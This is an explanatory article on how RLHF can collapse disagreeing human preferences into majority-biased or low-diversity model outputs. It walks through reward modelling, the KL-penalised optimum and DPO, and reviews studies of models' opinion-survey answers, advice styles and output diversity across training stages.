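# Preference collapse and majority bias in RLHF

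## How human disagreement becomes one reward and one policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists GPT-4 and Claude among the models trained this way.

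Many people judge the responses and they do not always agree, yet each response gets a single score. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where most disagreement is error and pooling the answers cancels some of it. It matters more for tastes, politics and morals. Training that only maximises the score can turn a close split among people into a model that gives one side's answer nearly every time. This is usually called preference collapse, meaning that the trained model gives almost no probability to responses that a substantial minority of people prefer. The minority's answer can be lost at several points. The comparisons may never have included it, the reward model may give it a low score, the training objective may push its probability towards zero, or the model may have rarely produced it even before any human feedback.

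### From judgements to a single score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later papers usually take as standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used its three steps to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. A toy example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is enough to follow the steps. The prompt is "Please suggest a drink", and the two possible answers are coffee and tea.

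The first step is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so people write sample answers and developers train the model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model will already suggest drinks, and it favors some over others because of its training text.

In the second step the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and labellers compare them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time; the team then broke each ranking into pairs. Suppose 100 labellers see coffee and tea side by side, and 51 choose coffee. The reward model has to turn this into two numbers, r_coffee and r_tea. It does so through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference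 between their scores:

P(coffee beats tea) = exp(r_coffee) / [exp(r_coffee) + exp(r_tea)] = σ(r_coffee − r_tea)

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. With 51 votes out of 100, the best fit puts coffee ahead by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. A 70 to 30 split would give a gap of 0.85, and 99 to 1 a gap of 4.6. So a reward model that fits its data well does keep the split, in the form of a gap between scores. (Only the gap carries information. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.)

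Other information is lost here. A hundred people who all waver between the drinks produce the same gap as 51 devoted coffee drinkers and 49 people who hate coffee. A central objection in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is that the usual techniques treat differences between evaluators as noise, when they may be real disagreement. Strength of preference is lost too. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic built an interface in which crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

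For more than two responses there is the Plackett–Luce model, in which people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(y | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′))

where x is the prompt, y a response, and the sum runs over all the possible responses. To get the probability of a full ranking, apply the formula to the first place, strike out the winner, apply it again to what is left, and multiply. If half of all people would pick coffee first, 30% tea and 20% water, the ranking coffee, tea, water has probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. The model also implies that tea beats water 60 to 40 whether or not coffee is on the menu. Real people need not be so tidy. Raheja and Pochhi point out that human preferences sometimes run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

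Xiao and colleagues call a language model *preference matching* when it gives responses in exactly the Plackett–Luce proportions. They require this only for prompts with no single correct answer.

### The objective and its optimum

The third step uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step and needed no further human labels.

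Almost everyone adds a penalty for straying from the model that the first step produced, which now serves as the reference model π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy tends to converge on single high-reward answers.

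The best policy under this objective has a simple form, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is then

Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

which is the same as

−β · Σ_y π(y) · log{ π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] }

The terms in the square brackets are positive but do not add up to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. In terms of π_opt the objective reads

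−β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z

The second term does not depend on the policy at all. The first is at most zero, and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt. The optimum is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The policy reweights the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/β). For the two drinks, the odds of coffee against tea are the reference model's odds multiplied by (51/49)^(1/β). If the reference model gives both drinks equal probability and β is 1, the policy suggests coffee 51% of the time, which matches the labellers. At β = 0.1 it suggests coffee about 60% of the time. A reference model that favoured tea would lower both figures, so an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a policy that matches the labellers.

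Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It solves the formula above for the reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting loss function is written entirely in terms of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, so developers can minimise it on the comparison data without reinforcement learning.

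### Fifty-one to forty-nine

Without the penalty, a policy that suggests coffee with probability p has an average reward of r_tea + 0.04p. This rises linearly to its maximum at p = 1, so the best policy answers coffee every time. Xiao and colleagues prove in general that maximising reward without a penalty puts all the probability on a highest-scoring response. They call this result "almost trivial", and it is, since a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest item.

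A 51 to 49 split produces the same policy as a 99 to 1 split. If 51 of the hundred labellers prefer coffee and two of them switch to tea, the model goes from always choosing coffee to always choosing tea. This happens even though the labellers answered honestly and the reward model recorded the split correctly.

The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training runs stop well short of that, so "every time" describes the objective's optimum rather than measured behavior. A penalty also changes that optimum. If the reference model picks coffee half the time, moving from an even split to always picking coffee raises average reward by 0.02 but adds a penalty of 0.69β, so even a modest β makes full collapse score worse than an even split in this example.

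If users share the labellers' tastes, a collapsed model that suggests coffee every time gives 51% of them the drink they prefer. A model that suggested the two drinks in proportion to their popularity would do so for slightly fewer, 50.02% (0.51² + 0.49²), so the case against collapse can't rest on the hit rate. It rests partly on the fact that the same people miss out every time, and partly on the fact that people also use models to find out what others want. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one. The decision could depend on whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, but the chain can't learn the size of the lead from a model that always gives the favourite.

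### What "collapse" refers to

The literature uses several overlapping terms for what can go wrong, and they are worth distinguishing. Plain majority bias is the mild case, in which the model favors the popular answer more than people do but still sometimes gives the other one. Xiao and colleagues illustrate it with people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a model that expresses a preference of 90 to 10. Preference collapse is the extreme case, in which the model never or almost never favors oranges.

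In mode collapse, the policy's outputs concentrate on one or a few responses, whether or not people disagree about them. This can happen without neglecting anyone's preference, as when a model always returns the same sentence offering coffee or tea. A model that recommends only coffee, in a hundred different phrasings, neglects tea drinkers even though its text is varied. Mode collapse can even be desirable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time.

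The optimal policy's probabilities include the reference model's probabilities as a factor, so if the reference model strongly favours tea, the policy can output tea nearly always even when most labellers chose coffee. Someone who sees only the lopsided output might call this majority bias and wrongly conclude that most labellers chose tea.

"Preference collapse" has two uses. Raheja and Pochhi apply it to reward maximisation without a penalty, the 51/49 case, in which the policy gives all its probability to the response most labellers prefer. They credit the term to Xiao and colleagues, who call that case "modal collapse" and reserve "preference collapse" for an extreme effect of the KL penalty. When the reference model gives one of two responses almost no probability, the penalty keeps it there, however high the response's reward. A KL penalty therefore helps with the first kind of collapse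 but causes the second, in which the reference model's favourite gets almost all the probability.

### How often labellers disagree

This matters because labellers often disagree. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time, so the disagreement rates were about 27% and 23%. In Anthropic's paper, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, a disagreement rate of about 37%. Xiao and colleagues cite the 37% and 23% figures but swap them, attributing 37% to disagreement between annotators in the InstructGPT paper and 23% to disagreement between annotators and researchers in Anthropic's. The mix-up may come from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human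 Feedback*, which combines three projects and both kinds of agreement into a single range of 63% to 77%.

The third project in that range, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), is more informative about the nature of the disagreement. Labellers and researchers agreed on about 73% of the comparisons used to train its reward model. Researchers agreed with each other on 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparison. Much of their disagreement was therefore due to oversight or ambiguity that discussion could clear up. It's hard to imagine discussion resolving a disagreement over coffee and tea, let alone abortion.

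Near-ties account for another part of the disagreement. In an agreement test for *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), expert annotators and members of the public each judged 209 pairs of responses, and could call the two equally good. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. The prompts covered topics such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, so the 4.5% is weak evidence of how often people disagree on questions of value.

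An agreement rate also does not show how people split on any one prompt. Two labellers who flip coins will agree half the time. A rate of 72.6% would result if every prompt divided people about 84 to 16, or if people were unanimous on 45% of prompts and evenly divided on the rest. The second case leaves far more room for collapse. These figures show that the reward model learns from people who often disagree, but not how much of that disagreement comes from a minority with a view of its own.

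### Three aims for a model that serves people who disagree

Judging whether a model has failed a minority requires some idea of what success would be. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three aims, and later work has kept its terms.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, possibly in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that are publicly acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. If asked for a drink, such a model mentions coffee and tea and perhaps says who might want which. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and too broad a standard produces false balance. The approach also doesn't suit one-word answers, which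 can't present two views. Sorensen and colleagues tentatively suggest that ordinary RLHF may already encourage pluralistic answers to the extent that users like them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model directly to give them.

A steerable model takes on the perspective that the prompt asks for. If the prompt says that the user comes from a family of tea drinkers, the model suggests tea as a tea drinker would. Such a model can still show what one might call default collapse, where it concentrates on one perspective whenever the prompt is neutral. The minority's view is then available only to people who know to ask for it. Developers must choose which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as nationality encourage stereotypes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalised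 reward models as a form of steerability.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 51% of that population would suggest coffee and 49% tea, the model suggests coffee in about 51% of conversations and tea in the rest. Preference matching does this for the people who labelled the data, as summarised by the reward model. Any single user still hears only one view, and the model expresses harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity unless developers filter them out.

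The aims can conflict. A model that always gives the same balanced paragraph satisfies the Overton aim but fails the distributional one if hardly anyone in the population talks like that. There is no agreement on which aim suits which use. One practical advantage of the distributional aim is that researchers can score it with standard measures of distance between distributions, provided they have a named population and a record of how its members answered. Opinion polls supply such records for multiple-choice questions about politics and society, but Sorensen and colleagues doubt that they exist for many open-ended requests.

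## Opinion surveys put to language models before and after tuning

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions came from 15 polls that Pew Research, an American polling organisation, held between 2017 and 2021 on subjects from guns to trust in science. Because Pew records which groups each respondent belongs to, the team could compare each model's answers with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people or those aged 65 and over. The nine models are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

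### How a model answers a poll

One prompt is enough to get a language model's distribution of answers to a survey question. The prompt contains the question and its lettered options, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Santurkar and colleagues take the probabilities of the letters, leave out the "refused" option and rescale the rest to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.30, B has 0.10 and the remainder belongs to tokens that aren't answers, the model's answer distribution is 75% A and 25% B.

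They compare the model's distribution of answers with people's using the 1-Wasserstein distance, W. The options on most Pew questions have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", so they number the options 1 to N. W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. The similarity score is 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over questions, with 1 a perfect match. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores better than one that always answers "not at all". The Kullback–Leibler divergence would rate both equally badly because it ignores the order.

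On a yes-or-no question that splits people 51 to 49, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.51, while a model that has understood nothing and spreads its probability evenly over the two answer letters scores 0.99. On a question that splits people 90 to 10, the first model scores 0.90 and the second 0.60. A high score may therefore only mean that the model is vague. This is a real possibility for base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions.

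### Over 99% on one answer

All 60 groups, even the least typical, resembled the American public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The most extreme was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues considered close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

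Unlike in the 51/49 case, a model that always gives the majority's answer here could be matching any of several majorities. Suppose 80% of liberals approve of a policy but only 45% of the whole public does. A model that approves 99% of the time has collapsed onto the majority view among liberals and contradicts the majority of the public. The labellers who judged the model's answers are another population, and the reference model's own leanings also carry over into the tuned policy. To find out which group's view text-davinci-003 had collapsed onto, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's answers towards that group's most common one, then compared the model's answers with both the real and the sharpened versions. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates.

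Base models most resembled people on lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards liberal, well-off, well-educated and less religious people. Calling this a move towards liberals is a little misleading, though, as the similarity scores for four OpenAI models show:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
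|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

text-davinci-003 resembles every one of these groups less than the base model does, liberals included. It lost 0.05 with liberals and 0.11 with the very conservative, which left liberals on top. Much of the loss had already happened in text-davinci-001, which OpenAI tuned by supervised fine-tuning alone. And because the score punishes concentration on closely split questions, some of the fall would occur in any model that became more decisive, whatever its politics.

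The leaning also varies by model and topic. AI21's tuned model kept much the same profile as the base models, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. The leaning of OpenAI's tuned models fits the labellers described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues do not name the labellers as the cause, because OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models. When they instructed the models to answer as a member of a given group, the match with that group usually improved a little, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

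### Seven countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models' survey answers with those of people in seven countries before and after tuning, and at intermediate stages where developers had released those models. They followed two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to four chat models. The questions came from a collection of cross-national surveys, and 245 of them had answers from all seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They measured agreement as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and tracked how much more each model agreed with Americans than with everyone else.

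Agreement with Americans exceeded agreement with Jordanians by 0.3 percentage points in the base version of Llama 2 and by 4.5 points in Llama 2 Chat. The gap between Americans and Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 points higher than with Americans in the base model but 3.5 points lower in the chat version. The same reversal occurred in all the other models, whereas the gaps between Americans and Germans or Australians hardly changed.

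These shifts are only a few points in whose answers a model resembles, and they don't measure how concentrated its answers are. People supplied the preferences for only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 supplied them for the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, so the shifts can't simply be blamed on American labellers.

Ryan and colleagues also used Starling to check whether a reward model's bias reaches the policy. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in 181 countries as answers, and ranked the countries by the reward model's scores. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, the ranking closely matched that of American adults, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Yet Starling's language model, which its developers had trained on that reward model, showed hardly any trace of this ranking. Its preferences among countries resembled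 those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the reward cannot change the answers to such questions if they don't come up during preference training. A biased reward model is therefore weak evidence about the policy on subjects that training did not cover.

### Whether people recognise their view in a written answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested written answers rather than multiple choice, which few people use when they consult a chatbot. They wanted to see whether the answers met the Overton aim of covering all the reasonable views. The 1,208 participants were representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and each received three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own short answers, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective,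 and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints.

A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the model's answer at least 4 on average. The model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, and a second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, participants fell into six clusters. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6 (0.33) unweighted and about 0.66 weighted.

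Plain scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0.38 and 0.40. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is still only 0.69.

The weighted scores bear more directly on majority bias. A model that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would score 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, and DeepSeek V3 scored slightly higher, at 0.530. The largest group often didn't feel represented either, so these models were not simply serving the majority at the minority's expense. Bigger clusters did give slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.25), but Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that those ratings are also noisier, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach. Another possible explanation is that hedged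 answers leave everyone half satisfied, but they leave the effect of hedging to later work. They tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage.

The model rankings are not stable. On the 15 overtly political questions, o4-mini had the best weighted score (0.54), but it had the worst (0.47) on the other 45. It also ranked first in a pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues with 100 people and 30 questions, but DeepSeek V3 ranked first in the full study.

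Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them, and report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. That figure overstates the agreement, because they replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, so the two rankings shared most of their data. The rank correlation between the eight predicted scores they list and the eight human scores is about 0.26. Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while participants ranked it second from bottom. The researchers ran only the automated version for GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so scores for those models need particular care. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends checking automated judges against people, especially for perspectives the judge is unlikely to know well.

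### Three models that nearly always reassure

Language models can also show a narrow range in how they answer. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) collected 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit, in 14 contexts, and compared the replies each community had selected with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They sort replies by how comforting they are and by whether they help the person face facts and decide for themselves. A "Healer" comforts constructively, and an "Enabler" is the failed version. A "Stoic" challenges constructively, and a "Doomer" is the failed version. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

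GPT-5.4-nano classified 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of the replies from the three models. The effective number of types (the exponential of the entropy, which is 1 if every reply is of one type and 5 if all five types are equally common) was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. Using other judges changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

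Kumar and colleagues mainly measured a failure to adapt to the situation, which can happen without a model overriding any minority. The result looks like majority bias because the most common type of human response has crowded out the rest, but the percentages combine different situations. People comforted one person and challenged another, which doesn't mean they would have disagreed about how to respond to the same person.

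They also tested the obvious remedy, which was to train a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, to imitate the human replies. This raised the effective number of types from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, at or above the human level, but made the advice worse. Where the human reply had been of the Stoic type, 57% to 68% of the imitations came out as Doomer. When 178 people with experience of giving advice compared the replies blind, they ranked each imitation above the original tuned model only about a quarter of the time, with little difference between judgments of what the advice-seeker would want now and what would help in the longer run. A better method took only the approach from the human replies and left the wording to the model, then added reinforcement learning on quality. A second panel of 159 expected more long-term help from that version, but also saw more potential for harm in it.

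### Wording, order and format

Language models are sensitive to prompt layout. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other templates and option orders, and report that their results held up. Such checks are necessary because, with only one order, a model that picks option A regardless of its content would look the same as a model with a firm opinion. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows two options in both orders and averages the probabilities. This removes the false opinion, but a model that always picks A then comes out at 50/50, just as an undecided model would. The two can be distinguished only by looking at the results for each order separately.

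The format matters more, because a multiple-choice poll doesn't allow a balanced answer. Developers encourage tuned models not to take sides on contentious issues, yet in the Pew test such models declined to answer as rarely as 1% to 2% of the time. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers when they wrote freely about questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when judging other answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorts written answers into yes, no, both and other, so a model that always answers "both" would count as even-handed, even if it picked a side when forced to choose a letter. Conversely, Dierking and colleagues found that some models which no longer chose the option for one side could still argue for that side in their own words.

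With free text, researchers have to decide what counts as a separate view. In a test on book reviews, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that models covered the individual aspects people write about much better than the combinations of aspects that make up a reviewer's perspective. Asking the model to write as different personas widened its coverage of aspects more than making its sampling more random did. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once the user has revealed a belief. These findings make it hard to assume that a model has fixed opinions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) attributes part of the instability of survey results to that assumption and instead treats a model as a mixture of personas.

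### Which part of tuning is responsible

A base model and its released chat version differ in much more than RLHF. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of RLHF in their only model that learned from human preferences. OLMo-3-7B is more useful because its developers published a checkpoint for each stage. On 1,652 requests for advice, Kumar and colleagues found that the Healer share was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after direct preference optimisation and 74.0% in the final version. About 43 points of the 47-point rise came before any training on preferences. The rise appeared with all three judges they tried, but the accompanying fall in diversity appeared with only one.

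Even this does not rule out an effect of preference training, because developers often fine-tune on text that an already tuned model wrote. Tülu 2's training examples, for instance, include answers by GPT-4. A model can therefore pick up habits that another company's model learned through RLHF, even during a stage that uses no preference data. To isolate the effect of one stage, researchers have to run the training themselves and change one thing at a time, as Dierking and colleagues do.

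A survey of many models also establishes less when their training overlaps. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two questionnaires to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and varied the identity that the prompt assigned, from philosopher to tax evader. It warns against treating the eight as independent, because they share training text and similar tuning recipes, and some have learned from the outputs of others. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites work by Röttger and colleagues (2026) that found the same political leanings in models from different providers. If the training of those models also overlapped, their agreement is much weaker evidence about RLHF than their number suggests.

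## Where in training the variety of answers is lost

To judge how much RLHF narrows a model's answers, one needs to know how narrow they were before it began. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure this by comparing the stages of training. Its models are long out of date, but later work still uses its measures.

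They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and compared three methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 120,000 posts with existing summaries. The second was RLHF, which started from the fine-tuned model and used a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons, with a KL weight β of 0.05. The third was best-of-16, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses a reward model but no reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

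The models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and diversity was measured in two ways. Per-input diversity is how much the 16 summaries of one post differ, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is how much the summaries of different posts differ, using one summary per post. A model that always gives the same summary of a given post has no per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity can still be high. If both are low, the model writes in much the same way whatever the prompt.

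Kirk and colleagues scored both kinds of diversity in three ways:

- Distinct n-grams counts the different sequences of one to five words, with an adjustment for length, and so measures variety of wording.
- Sentence-BERT turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings.
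- The NLI score uses a classifier for natural language inference, which judges whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. More contradictions mean a higher score.

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF gave much lower per-input diversity than supervised fine-tuning, in both wording and meaning. Across inputs, the drop was small. Best-of-16 was at least as varied across inputs as the fine-tuned model on those two scores, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the loss of diversity. The NLI score hardly differed between the models. On a second task, following general instructions, early tests showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures don't work well on longer texts. Either way, the result rests on summaries of Reddit posts, where people have little reason to want opposing answers.

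They also tried raising β, the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Per-input diversity fell further, and so did quality. A heavier penalty should have restored some variety, since the fine-tuned model was more varied than the RLHF model. In theory, the optimal policy returns to the fine-tuned model when β is large enough, but variety doesn't have to rise steadily as β increases, and a real training run may end far from the optimum.

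RLHF also had benefits. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the RLHF model's answers to the supervised fine-tuned model's, including on kinds of text that the training had not covered. Kirk and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the base model, so they could not detect any loss during supervised fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training differ depending on whether one measures the model's next-token predictions or its finished outputs.

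### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, as Kumar and colleagues did, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt from each of 13 checkpoints. The prompts covered 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories and contested questions.

The checkpoints belong to three lineages. The Think models learn to reason before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples generated by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and was followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models had the same three stages, but their data came from a broader range of sources, including several GPT models. For the RL-Zero models, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base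 model. Karouzos and colleagues scored only the final answers, not the reasoning, in all three lineages. The table gives the change in semantic diversity (the Sentence-BERT score) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
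| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity in the Think lineage and 23% in another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much diversity remained after the earlier stage. Think had little left to lose after fine-tuning on the output of two models. Both lineages ended up about equally diverse, so the other lineage's broader set of examples seems to have delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

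The comparison is less direct than the table suggests, though, because Instruct was fine-tuned from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. Fine-tuning on the broader data reversed about two fifths of that loss, leaving Instruct's 38%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model, and they leave a direct test of the data to future work.

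This is also not quite RLHF, because the reinforcement learning rewarded things like correct answers and working code, and GPT models judged some of the preference pairs. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning with such rewards and no KL penalty can leave variety nearly intact, but those models also learned less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

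Another model family also lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had successive versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems, and scored the variety of the results on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 25 of the 35 points were lost before any training on preferences. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for the reassuring tone of OLMo-3-7B's advice.

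Some of the loss is welcome, because a base model that gets half its sums wrong gives more varied answers than one that gets them right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety among correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program can check them. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. No such check is possible for questions of value, where the Think model's loss was among the largest, at 78% on prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics.

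### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching models helps a user who is tired of one model's answers only if the other model answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do differ, using 100 open-ended requests chosen from about 26,000 that people had sent to chatbots. They collected 50 responses to each request from more than 70 models, and report 25 of the models in detail.

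The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's 50 responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same nine words. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own style.

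These numbers need a baseline for comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired responses have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests. Two poems about autumn will be more alike than a poem and a recipe, even if the poets have nothing in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of their similarity. Nobody gave the same requests to people, so we don't know how much of the remaining similarity is peculiar to machines.

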